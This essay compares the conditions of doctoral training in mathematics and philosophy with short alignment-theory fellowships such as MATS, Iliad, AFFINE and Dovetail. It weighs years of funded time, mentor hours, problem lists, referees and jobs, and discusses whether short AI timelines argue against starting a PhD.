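# Conditions of doctoral training in mathematics and philosophy that alignment theory mentoring lacks

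## What do the doctorate and the alignment fellowship each provide?

A doctorate is the usual training for research in mathematics or philosophy. The student works for several years under a supervisor, an established researcher who suggests problems and reads drafts. Ideally, the supervisor also passes on research judgment, which is the ability to tell which problems are worth attempting, which approaches may work and which results matter. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. People who want to do theoretical research on it mostly learn through fellowships instead. A fellowship is a funded programme of weeks or months in which a newcomer does alignment research under a mentor.

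The job of a mentor in alignment theory looks much like that of a doctoral supervisor. But the supervisor can rely on a department that supports the student for years, problems that earlier researchers left open, colleagues who can judge a result, journals that will check it, and universities that may hire the student because of it. The mentor may be just as good a teacher but have much less of this support.

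### What alignment theorists work on

Alignment theory is research that uses mathematics or conceptual argument, more than experiments on current models, to work out how AI systems could reliably pursue intended goals. Some of it concerns the kind of system that companies already build. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes the typical question of when neural networks that appear aligned on their training data stop behaving that way in new situations. This is hard to answer because the training data determine a network's behaviour only on the inputs they contain. Infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ on other inputs, and a theorist would like to know which of them training will produce, and why.

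Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that studies what agents, goals, beliefs and trust are in general, mostly through definitions and proofs. Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) compares the field's ambition to that of Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies that they could previously only describe. The hope is to define agents mathematically, well enough to prove theorems about how they will act. Abram Demski, who mentors at MATS, a research-training nonprofit that runs fellowships in Berkeley and London, gives applicants this example of a research question: "When should one boundedly rational learning-theoretic process come to trust another?" A boundedly rational process is a reasoner with limited time and memory, such as a person deciding whether to rely on an AI whose reasoning is too long to check. An answer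 would need a definition of trust that captures what people care about, and then a proof of when such trust is justified.

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) explains why experiments, which most sciences would use to test a proposed answer, are of little help in this work. The agents in question are far more powerful than any that exist, and building one to see what happens would be the disaster that the research aims to prevent. Today's models, in Altair's view, do not yet display the phenomenon. Altair also thinks that researchers already have enough data but lack understanding, and cites Alan Turing as a precedent, since it is hard to believe that Turing got stuck on the 1936 paper that founded the theory of computation and solved the problem by running an experiment.

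A commenter under the essay found this unconvincing. Humans and current language models are both partly agent-like, the commenter argued, and anyone can query the models cheaply. If a theory of agency tells us nothing about either, there is little reason to expect it to hold for systems between them and a superintelligence. The commenter added that Turing's success may be a poor guide, since people forget the many elegant formalisms that turned out to describe nothing. Another commenter listed concepts that began with armchair reasoning, from Galileo's relativity to information theory, and the first replied that experiments had then sorted the good ones from the bad.

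The objector has a point about refutation, since a theory that gets humans or present-day models wrong is in trouble, and a theorist who never checks will not find out. But passing such a test would not show that the theory holds for much stronger systems, which is the case that matters. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that theorists and experimenters alike work on a proxy for the real problem and have to hope that their solutions carry over. Experimenters can at least read what current models produce. *Alignment is not solved* warns that this advantage may not last, because once people cannot follow what a model does, improving it becomes like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

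A learner therefore has to check a result for both correctness and relevance. A result is correct if its conclusion follows from its stated assumptions, which a proof can establish. A correct result is relevant if it bears on the question its author set out to answer. A fellow could prove a correct theorem about trust and discover only years later, or never, that its definition of trust did not fit the question.

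### The doctorate in mathematics and in philosophy

Doctoral students in American mathematics departments begin with courses and exams, and do research later. In Tulane University's *Ph.D. Program Requirements*, students take foundational courses in the first year. They pass two qualifying exams by the start of the second spring and choose a dissertation advisor during that year. They take an oral exam at the end of the third year. The fourth and fifth years are for the prospectus (a written plan for the dissertation), research and a final defence. UC San Diego's *Steps to completing your PhD* advises students to look for an advisor during the exam period by going to seminars and talking to faculty, so that they choose one after a year or more of searching. At UC Irvine, a committee must approve a written proposal before the end of the third year. UC Irvine's *Doctor of Philosophy in Mathematics*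 gives an average time to completion of five years and a maximum of seven, with no financial support from the department after the sixth.

Philosophy departments also start with courses, but students then spend longer deciding what the dissertation is about. Columbia University's *PhD in Philosophy* describes two years of coursework, a third year for developing a proposal, supported by a seminar, and then the dissertation. Every student receives financial aid, including fellowships and paid teaching. University of Pittsburgh's *Distribution/Course Work Requirements* requires students to defend a prospectus before a committee, one of whose members must come from outside the department's primary faculty. They then write up to 250 pages under the committee's direction and take a final oral exam with the same committee. Pittsburgh students must also teach or assist in at least two different courses.

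In all of these programmes, the supervisor is one part of a larger arrangement. Below, "condition" means one of five of the other parts, each a feature of a field's surroundings that helps apprenticeship work whoever the supervisor is.

- Years of funded time let a student learn the background, fail at a problem or two and start again before anyone needs to see a result.
- Inherited problems give a beginner something to attempt that experienced people already consider worth the trouble, most conveniently through a problem list, a shared public stock of open questions.
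- Agreement on results lets a student find out whether an attempt succeeded, and without that it is hard to see how anybody's research judgment could improve.
- Referees, the outside experts who examine a paper before a journal accepts it, catch the mistakes that student and supervisor both missed.
- Jobs that reward the work make it sensible to spend years on something slow.

### The routes into alignment theory in 2026

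MATS is the largest of the programmes described here, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors across all subjects in its summer 2026 cohort. It then moved to three cohorts a year, and its first autumn programme ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. Fellows in that cohort received $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget, according to MATS (2026). Theory, one of seven tracks, covers agent foundations, formal models of trust, the theory of what happens inside neural networks, and the moral status of AI systems.

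The theory track does not require a degree. MATS asks for mathematical maturity, the independence to work on open-ended questions, and clear writing about abstract ideas, preferably with existing written work that the selectors can read. Strong past applicants were mathematicians, theoretical physicists, theoretical computer scientists, formal philosophers and economic theorists. Applicants apply first to a track and then to particular mentors within it, and MATS compares this second step to approaching PhD supervisors.

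Fellows generally get at least an hour a week with their mentor, but the amount varies a good deal. By default, Demski meets each fellow alone for an hour a week and holds a two-hour weekly group meeting, for a total of about thirty hours over the ten weeks. At the Alignment Research Center, a small Berkeley nonprofit that seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual, and fellows spend roughly a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. One mentor, who studies how groups of agents interact, comes in about two days a week and is available to talk throughout, while another meets fellows online for an hour. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps them plan and get unstuck.

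Fellows have little time to explore different topics. Demski aims to settle each fellow's topic by the second week. MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a closing symposium. The theory track expects a paper, technical report, conceptual write-up or formal result by then. MATS acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than experimental work and expects many fellows to go on refining their results afterwards. Some receive a funded extension of six to twelve months after the main programme to do so. Across all tracks, about 80% of the fellows in recent cohorts who applied for an extension received one. Even with the longest extension, the fellowship lasts only about fourteen months, by which time a Tulane student may not have finished the qualifying exams.

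That comparison slightly favours the doctorate, because some fellows already have one. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, allows for this by separating teaching from research. Its Intensive is a taught course, normally four weeks long, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. The April 2026 course had twenty one-day modules, made up of lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematics exercises. One module was called "Agent Foundations", and others covered idealised agents, reward learning and debate between AI systems. Most students have a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but an organiser told one enquirer that some undergraduate calculus and probability, with self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would probably have been enough for the April course, which gave places to 16 of its 40 applicants.

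The Iliad Fellowship is for much more experienced people. *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026) relays a call for applicants with a PhD, a postdoctoral post or equivalent research experience in mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science or a related subject. Fellows work with a mentor for three months and are meant to produce a detailed research proposal. Doctoral students write theirs around the third or fourth year, before their main research. Iliad fellows in effect repeat the proposal stage in a new field, which seems realistic in three months, but it is unclear who will pay for the research they propose.

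Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) gives the autumn dates. The Fellowship ran in London from 7 September to 4 December, with $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Intensives began in London on 7 September, in Berkeley on 5 October and in London again on 2 November, each with a $5,000 allowance, and Iliad selected participants for all of them by "estimated mathematical strength". Iliad (2026) later added three more Fellowship cohorts, of eleven or fourteen weeks, to start before the end of the year, explaining that "Timelines are short." Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some transformative level of ability, and anyone who expects that soon has an obvious reason to train people quickly.

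The AFFINE seminar took thirty people to Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. It was free, including food and lodging, and the organisers particularly wanted people who had not yet engaged with alignment in depth. Participants did not have to do original research. They read, argued and taught one another, on the theory that explaining a topic is the surest way to understand it. Two mentors lived on site full time, and others, including Demski, visited or joined remotely. The organisers report in *AFFINE: a retrospective* (2026) that participants gained most of their expertise from their peers, helped by an app on which people could volunteer to explain a subject. The organisers argue that programmes demanding quick output steer newcomers away from foundational problems. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but found that participants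 did not believe it.

AFFINE originally planned to follow the seminar with a full-year fellowship for about ten of the participants, again without expecting promising new results within the year. Of these programmes, the fellowship would have come closest to providing the time that a doctorate does. It depended on funding and was still only a plan after the seminar ended. When AFFINE later requested funding, it had a second seminar scheduled for January.

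Set against the five conditions, the programmes give roughly the following picture. It is a first impression, and each row still needs testing.

| Condition | Mathematics doctorate | Philosophy doctorate | Alignment theory fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of time | About five, mostly funded | Three before the dissertation proper, then the writing | One to three months; up to a year more for some |
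| Inherited problems | Many, often precisely stated | Many, often very old | Mostly the mentor's own agenda |
| Agreement on results | Strong on correctness | Weak on conclusions, stronger on the quality of an argument | Strong on proofs, weak on relevance |
| Referees | Established journals | Established journals | Few; Iliad is helping to start a journal |
| Jobs that reward the work | University posts, too few for all graduates | University posts, too few for all graduates | Some posts at nonprofits and AI companies |

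The two doctorates also differ, most of all in how much agreement their fields reach. Mathematicians who read a proof carefully nearly always agree on whether it is correct, while philosophers can accept that an argument is valid and still disagree for generations about its premises. Philosophy departments do train philosophers, though, so an apprenticeship can work without agreement about the answers. Perhaps the years of training, the referees and the jobs make up for the lack of agreement, in which case that lack would do more harm in a field without them.

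Alignment theory needs both mathematics and philosophy. Demski tells applicants to the MATS stream that fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill *times* mathematical skill. A strong philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and a strong mathematician with almost no philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are worth having. A mathematics department can teach students to prove theorems, but they rarely have to ask whether their definitions describe anything outside mathematics. Researchers in agent foundations have to ask this about nearly every definition, and a fellow has about ten weeks to start learning how to answer it.

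## What do five years allow that ten weeks do not?

The median time to earn a mathematics doctorate in the United States was 5.8 years for 2024 graduates, measured from the start of the doctoral programme, according to *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients*, a table by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The median was 5.1 years in applied mathematics and 5.0 in statistics. The time taken is close to what it was half a century ago. For mathematics and statistics together, the median from the start of graduate school was 6.3 years in 1974, 7.2 in 1994 and 6.1 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

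Philosophers probably take longer. The median humanities doctorate took 6.9 years, according to Daily Nous' *Recent Data About Philosophy PhDs* (2022), though philosophy may differ somewhat.

British doctorates are shorter than American ones. Grad Coach's *How Long Does a PhD Take*, a guide for students, cites a British funder that pays for three and a half years of full-time study. British students usually begin research straight away, often after a master's degree, whereas Americans spend much of the first two years on courses and exams. Without those two years, the American mathematician has a little under four years for research, close to the British figure. That is probably the fairer number to compare with a ten-week fellowship, since most fellowships do not try to teach a whole subject.

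### What students do with the time

Students spend some of the five years learning background, although most arrive with a lot of it. NCSES found that about 86% of the 2024 mathematics graduates already had a bachelor's degree in the same broad field. Such a student starts research after about six years of mathematics, four as an undergraduate and two in graduate courses, taught mostly from textbooks and by lecturers who have taught the material before.

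Newcomers to alignment theory cannot always learn the background this way, because researchers have not written some of it down. Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, describes starting full-time technical work in January 2026 with John Wentworth, who studies natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts. Duleba had a solid background in computer science and software engineering but had so far spent the year mostly studying. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gave Duleba about a week of material to work through. Much of what Wentworth knew had no proper write-up, so Duleba planned to produce one before starting what Duleba regards as the real work.

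Students also need time to fail. A doctoral student with nearly four years for research can spend six months on a hopeless problem, drop it and still write a thesis. A fellow who settles on a topic in week two and presents in week ten has only eight weeks, so finding out in week six that the problem is hopeless more or less ends the project. A project may also fail through no fault of the fellow. Harwood, a researcher in agent foundations, and a colleague planned to attempt a problem that carried a cash prize, but the people offering the prize published a proof just before the two began. They sensibly studied the proofs instead, but they had lost their chance at the original result.

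The third use of the years, which is harder to see from outside, is to develop research judgment. A student who thinks an approach will work is making a prediction, and judgment presumably improves when the student learns whether such predictions were right and has to ask why. If it takes six months to find out whether an approach to a theoretical problem works, a student with three and a half years for research learns the outcome of about seven approaches, while a ten-week fellow leaves before learning the first. The real interval varies enormously between problems, but a fellowship is short enough that the conclusion holds for most reasonable guesses.

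A good mentor can help a fellow more quickly learn to judge research approaches. They can each guess which of two approaches is better and compare reasons the same afternoon, instead of waiting half a year for results. But the lesson is then only as good as the mentor's judgment, which in alignment theory has usually had few tests. A mentor may know from experience which proofs tend to work, but have seldom found out which theorems mattered.

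### Hours with a mentor

If a doctoral supervisor and a fellowship mentor both give an hour a week, the fellow gets 10 hours over ten weeks and the doctoral student gets 200 over five years of 40 working weeks each. This twenty-to-one ratio assumes the fellow gets only the minimum of an hour a week, and several of the MATS theory streams offer more. The table also includes the twelve-month extension, assuming meetings continue at the same rate for 52 more weeks.

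| Arrangement | Hours a week | Weeks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship with the minimum contact | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Alignment Research Center, busier mentors | 2 to 3 | 10 | 20 to 30 |
| Demski's stream, counting group meetings | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Minimum contact plus a twelve-month extension | 1 | 62 | 62 |
| Three hours a week plus a twelve-month extension | 3 | 62 | 186 |
| Doctorate | 1 | 200 | 200 |

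Contact time is harder to estimate for the mentor who comes in about two days a week. Two full days a week for ten weeks is around 150 hours, but all the fellows in the stream share that time, and nobody spends the whole day in conversation.

The figure for the doctorate is also too high for many American students, who have no supervisor at first. A student who finds a supervisor halfway through the second year of a five-year doctorate gets about 140 hours of supervision, fewer than a fellow with three hours a week and a full extension. But lecturers have already taught the doctoral student the background, whereas a mentor in alignment theory often has to spend the weekly hour explaining it.

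So a generous mentor could come close to matching a supervisor's hours within about a year. It is much less clear that the fellow could use them equally well. If a few hours with Wentworth gave Duleba a week of work, doubling the hours would mostly have produced a backlog. And however many meetings a fellow has in week three, they cannot learn then whether the approach chosen in week two will have worked by the following spring.

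### The Dovetail fellowship

Alex Altair, whose agent foundations agenda appeared above, tried out a short fellowship in late 2024. Fourteen people applied, and Altair interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow continued from an earlier project Altair had led at AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers join small research teams. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's future, had provided $60,000. The fellows earned $25 an hour and chose their own hours. By mid-February 2025 they had worked about 1,000 hours in total, at a cost of about $24,000.

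In that time the fellows wrote four explainers (posts that set out existing results for other researchers), two posts with small original results, and two opinion pieces. They read papers and a textbook together, and Altair set up a website for the group, now called Dovetail. None of them wrote a paper. Altair said that they did not yet have results to put in one, and that writing one anyway would mostly have wasted readers' time.

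In one of the posts listed in Dovetail's *Our Writings*, a member of the group explains the Good Regulator Theorem. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 to have proved that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, though people still dispute whether their proof shows this. Another post proves a version for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge of its environment and tries to make an outcome as predictable as possible. Explaining a theorem is a fairly natural way into research, since a person who has explained a proof line by line knows which assumptions it uses and can try to weaken one. Altair encouraged explainers partly for this reason, while admitting that they took time from new results.

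Altair's main finding was that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed, which was the whole length of the fellowship. Much the same had happened with a different group at AI Safety Camp. These months were part-time, however. A thousand hours among four people is 250 hours each, or a little over six weeks at forty hours a week. When Dovetail advertised its next fellowship in 2025, it told applicants that getting up to speed seemed to take roughly six weeks, which may well be the same amount of work. If so, a full-time fellow has about four of the ten weeks left, and Dovetail warned in the same advert that its kind of question seemed to need more than ten weeks to yield results.

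Some of the slowness may have come from the mentoring, and Altair thought so too. Altair had not produced a result in three years of research, was still working through the graduate mathematics curriculum alone, and could not keep up with the technical side of four separate projects. Altair had let each fellow pick the project they liked best, but later thought some would have been just as happy sharing one, and wished the fellows had presented their work to one another a few weeks in. Altair also knew of people who had produced comparable results in three months.

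There was evidence on the other side. A funder had backed the project, several people had chosen to spend much of their time in Altair's groups, and the anonymous feedback was almost entirely positive. Altair gave this limited weight, having seen others repeatedly attract money and collaborators but, in Altair's opinion, use neither well.

With four fellows, one mentor and no comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether the three-month figure reflects a hard subject or an inexperienced teacher. A mathematics student's supervisor has nearly always finished a doctorate and published theorems, so a department seldom has to wonder whether its supervisors can do research. Altair had no department to ask when it faced that doubt while running the programme.

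### What came after the first three months

Altair extended the fellowship by three or four months, expecting results to be much more likely the second time. The exact results of those months are hard to isolate because the work continued as part of a longer collaboration. Dovetail won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, and by September 2025 Alfred Harwood, one of the first fellows, was leading the group with Altair. In February 2026, Harwood, Altair and Faustino, another of the first fellows, published *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*.

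The paper is about world models, the internal pictures of the world that capable agents seem to need. If an agent always does the best thing for some goal, an observer who can see its policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation, can learn about its environment. Each policy is best in only some environments, so the observer can rule out the others. The policy carries *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states the environment can be in and *m* is the number of actions available in each. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. In general, *n* log *m* bits is exactly what it takes to single out one of the *m* to the power *n* ways of assigning an action to every state. The result holds for any reward that is not the same everywhere, and for the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

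This is a proper theorem, and it came about seventeen months after Altair first advertised for fellows. Seventeen months into a doctorate, an American student is around the middle of the second year and may still be taking exams. This is not slow by academic standards, but it took several times the length of the original fellowship and required a second grant.

Another Dovetail fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, was much quicker. Cifuentes joined in November 2025, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), dated 4 February 2026, extended a recent theorem by other researchers. The original theorem is roughly that an observer who can set tasks for a capable enough agent can work out from the agent's choices alone how its world behaves.

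Suppose that pressing a lever sometimes opens a door, and the observer wants to know how often. The observer has the agent press the lever 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most 40 times or having it open more than 40 times. The agent's first move commits it to a goal. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, which tells the observer whether the door typically opens more than 40 times in 100. The observer then repeats the offer with other numbers until the agent's choice flips. If it flips at 30, the door opens about 30% of the time. By doing this for every action in every state, the observer can reconstruct the rules of the whole environment, with an error that shrinks as the goals get longer.

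The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see everything relevant about its surroundings. Cifuentes removed both assumptions. An agent that randomises may sometimes commit to the worse goal, but if it does somewhat more than half as well as the best possible agent on every goal, it will lean towards the likelier goal whenever the difference in likelihood is large. The observer can therefore still estimate where the agent's preference flips, though less accurately. Cifuentes also greatly reduced the number of goals the agent must be good at, from one that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals to one that grows exponentially.

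These improvements took about three months, which seems to contradict Dovetail's warning that results take longer. Cifuentes was probably faster because there was no need to invent a formalism. The framework, theorem and proof already existed, and Dovetail had suggested adapting this result in its advert for fellows. Most of the cohort had less to build on, and Cifuentes's talk is the only one in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* that comes with a paper. The other projects include an introduction to computational mechanics, a survey of theorems about when goals can be expressed as rewards, and early work on which agents a finite machine can imitate.

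### Ten weeks in Duluth

Mathematicians have long known that beginners can prove new theorems in a summer, given the right problem. Joseph Gallian started the best-known American summer research programme for mathematics undergraduates at the University of Minnesota Duluth in 1977 and directed it for more than forty years. Students came for about ten weeks, the length of the autumn MATS fellowship, and their work has led to more than 200 papers in professional journals.

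Before the students arrived, Gallian looked for recently posed problems that a strong undergraduate could understand without months of reading and that seemed likely to yield at least a partial result. Many came from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, where a student can often understand the question on the first day and test an idea on small cases by the evening. He also chose the students, who were among the strongest undergraduates in the country. They lived near one another and talked about their work, and former participants came back as advisers and visitors. There were also journals that published the sort of results the students proved.

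The students learned some research judgment. They had to decide which approach to try, and because small cases gave quick answers, they could find out many times in one summer that they were wrong. They also learned what a finished piece of mathematics looks like. But Gallian had already decided which problems were worth attempting. A student given a problem with a good chance of progress would learn little about recognising a hopeless one or finding the next problem.

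It would also be hard to show what the summer itself taught, because such students would probably have done well anyway. Gallian's programme led into the slow apprenticeship but did not replace it. A great many of its students went on to doctorates, where they had years to learn the rest.

Cifuentes's project looks much like a Duluth project, as do some others that Dovetail suggested, such as extending a theorem about a controller that acts once to one that acts repeatedly. Most problems in agent foundations are not like this. Dovetail describes nearly all its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that the first job is to find the right definitions. It also suggested making progress on formalising the fragility of value, the worry that a description of human values with one small part missing might lead to a future with almost nothing of value in it. A fellow could work on that for ten weeks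 and not know whether the definitions were any good. A mentor who wanted papers by the end of the summer would be wise to avoid such problems, and the fellows would then get no practice at the part of the work most peculiar to the field.

### Extensions

Many fellowships now pay some fellows to stay longer. At MATS, about 80% of recent applicants for an extension got one. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London on AI safety and governance, reported that 70% of the fellows in its most recent cohort who applied for an extension received funding for up to six more months. Both percentages leave out fellows who did not apply, some of whom may have expected a refusal, and neither is specific to theory.

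An extension helps a good deal with failure, because a fellow with an extra year can abandon the first problem and try another. The fellow might also see how two or three predictions turned out. An extension also suits people who spend the first ten weeks mainly learning the background, as Altair's fellows did.

The decision about whether a fellow can continue comes at the end of the short programme. MATS invites applications from fellows who show strong research potential during the main phase, and the extension typically begins about two weeks after that phase finishes. Dovetail describes its ten weeks as an extended work trial for a longer collaboration. A fellow who hopes to stay therefore has a reason to pick a problem that will look promising by week ten, which may not be the problem most worth a year of work. Doctoral students are also assessed, but the first assessments mostly test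 background knowledge, and the thesis proposal comes after two or three years.

An organiser could offer a year from the start and keep the right to end it early. This would put more money at risk, and because organisers know so little about applicants at admission, some of it would go to people who turned out not to suit the work. Dovetail's choice of a short trial is understandable for a small group on a temporary grant. The group advertised ten-week places again in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Fellowship (2026)*, so it evidently still finds the format useful.

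Some apprenticeships continue without a formal extension. Demski took four mentees through AI Safety Camp in spring 2025, and *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports that the weekly meetings have continued since and are open to others. Two of the mentees became coauthors of Demski's paper on trust, which already existed in draft before they arrived. Joining a paper halfway is another way to get a beginner to a result quickly. The coauthors could see how an experienced researcher revises definitions and answers objections, though Demski had chosen the question the year before. Open-ended meetings need little funding, but they provide no income, so they mostly help people who have an income from something else.

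### Fellows who trained somewhere else

Several programmes avoid much of the problem by admitting people who are already researchers. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) ran its first summer fellowship in 2022 for scholars from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy, most of them with graduate-level research experience. The fellowship had 20 fellows and 14 mentors and lasted twelve weeks, following a six-week reading group on AI risk. PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten fellows had made interesting progress, but that too little of it had become something others could read in that time. Fellows with little research experience had struggled more, and the organisers expected to admit fewer of them in future. They were also considering a separate programme of six months or more for people who could already work independently.

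Even trained researchers found twelve weeks tight. The organisers attributed this partly to academic habits, since some fellows aimed for full papers when a forum post would have shared the idea sooner. That is plausible, but a scholar who has spent years learning how much checking a claim needs might reasonably hesitate to post it early. The organisers also estimated progress themselves, soon after the programme ended.

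The Iliad Fellowship, which requires a doctorate or equivalent experience, goes further. According to a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, it helps fellows secure 6 to 24 months of funding from philanthropic donors for the research they propose. If the donors agree, a trained mathematician has a reasonable amount of time to do serious work in a new field. The arrangement resembles a postdoctoral post, the temporary research job that many academics take after the PhD.

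Such a fellow learned to do research before the three-month fellowship began. A typical American mathematician arrives with 5.8 years of doctoral training, for which a university and usually a public funder have already paid. The fellow knows how to write a proof, how it feels to be stuck for months, and roughly when to give up. If the Iliad Fellowship does well, that will be evidence that trained mathematicians can change fields quickly, but almost no evidence about whether someone without that training could learn research through fellowships alone. Dovetail also accepts undergraduates, who are a better test, and so far the quick results there have come from extending other people's theorems.

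Recruiting from doctoral programmes also worsens the shortage of mentors in one respect. Trained mathematicians need less help with proofs and more help deciding which theorems would matter for alignment, and only a few people can offer the second kind of help. PIBBSS called mentorship scarce in 2022 and considered running part of its programme without mentors. Altair turned down some applicants because they were already too advanced in mathematics or in their careers for Altair to help them.

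## Do short AI timelines rule out slow training?

A person can believe that five years of training are far better than ten weeks and still think there isn't time for five years. When Iliad added three Fellowship cohorts in 2026, it cited the number and quality of the applicants it already had and argued that "the sooner we can onboard people into the alignment field, the better." But the Fellowship asks for a doctorate or similar experience, so most of those applicants had presumably done their slow training already. Iliad wants trained mathematicians to change fields quickly, which is no reason for a new graduate to skip the doctorate.

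### The argument against starting

*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025), a talk to young scientists, makes a blunter case, against the doctorate itself. Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described a doctoral student who expected that in about three years there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. Later in the same conversation, the student planned to finish the doctorate in a couple of years, take a postdoc and then see which faculty jobs were available. Sohl-Dickstein complained that people believe such a forecast over beers and forget it when they plan their lives.

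Sohl-Dickstein also warned in the talk that a researcher might work extremely hard on a project for two years, when someone who waited two years could do the same project with AI in three days. Sohl-Dickstein therefore recommended targeted projects in fairly large teams, which finish sooner, but admitted that this discourages open-ended exploration and found that consequence horrifying but probably true. Discouraging exploration would badly hurt agent foundations, where much of the work is exploring which definitions to use.

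Sohl-Dickstein (2026) gave the talk again at a machine-learning conference in April 2026 and at Stanford in June. At Stanford, Sohl-Dickstein said AGI might arrive within three years and warned young researchers against treating the doctorate, postdoc and tenured job as the safe route, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the original talk, Sohl-Dickstein also concluded that if no career is safe, people should stop trading ambition for safety and do what they most want to do. A student who most wants to spend five years on the theory of agents could reasonably take that as encouragement.

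*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who started a doctorate in AI safety in Germany and left it, objects that the degree ties a person down for three to seven years when timelines might be short. Several of its other complaints concern experimental work. For example, universities lack computing power and access to unreleased models, but a person proving theorems about agents needs neither. The post also says that people learn best from quick feedback, and that doctoral students wait months or years to find out whether a project worked, but this is true of theory anywhere, including in fellowships. It grants that people develop research judgment through the freedom to have ideas and watch them fail.

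A commenter on the post thought that anyone who wants to do research should take a doctorate if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to get without already having the degree. Students can still attend fellowships during it. This seems right for theory, where a ten-week summer programme fits easily into a five-year degree.

### The case for starting anyway

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) addresses people who have just finished MATS or a similar programme and have no firm plans. AI safety is short of research leads who can devise and run a research agenda, and the post notes that they often have doctorates. It adds that a doctorate provides steadier funding than a series of short grants, with about as much freedom.

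A doctorate could plausibly produce more research leads than the alternatives, because a student has some choice of agenda and can compare the supervisor's opinion with those of other professors, postdocs and older students. An employee mostly carries out an agenda that someone else has chosen, and an independent researcher chooses the agenda but may have nobody to say that an idea is hopeless. But universities also admit people who already show promise, some of whom would have become research leads anyway. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that the people leading the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, gives faster feedback than theory, so a theorist may need experienced people nearby more than an interpretability researcher does.

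The 2024 post also argues that a doctorate doesn't lock anyone in, because a student who decides that time is running out can leave, though possibly with an annoyed supervisor. This is an advantage only if the student notices in time, and an American student who leaves after two years will have done mostly courses and exams. Admission is slow too. Many American programmes have December deadlines for a start the following September, so someone who decides in January to apply waits about twenty months to begin.

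The doctorate still had defenders in late 2026. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) tells doctoral students at MIT that something forecast to take *N* years could take 10*N*. Isola also thinks that AI tools will only somewhat shorten the time a person needs to become an expert, because the human brain sets the pace. In response to worries about obsolescence, Isola argues that next year's AI may depend on the work people do this year, and that doctoral students can change direction when the frontier moves.

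Chu (2026) argues in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* that if society stops training experts, the people who are supposed to oversee AI will not understand the research well enough to correct its mistakes. That is a good reason for some people to keep doing doctorates, but a weaker one for a person choosing now, who would graduate in about 2031 or 2032. If the dangerous systems arrive in 2028, the experts overseeing them will be people who have already trained.

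All of these writers have a stake in the question. Isola runs a laboratory that depends on doctoral students, and Sohl-Dickstein works for a company that has bet on fast progress. They disagree partly about what a doctorate does for people and partly about AI timelines.

### What the forecasts are about

The best-documented forecast also gives one of the latest dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in *every*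 mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so they are earlier than the panel's overall view. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts a 50% chance in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because the product of two medians may not match what any panellist thinks.

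For a theorist, though, 2050 is probably too late, because AI could make a beginner's theorems pointless long before it outperforms nearly every accountant and lawyer. The panel may also be too cautious about progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

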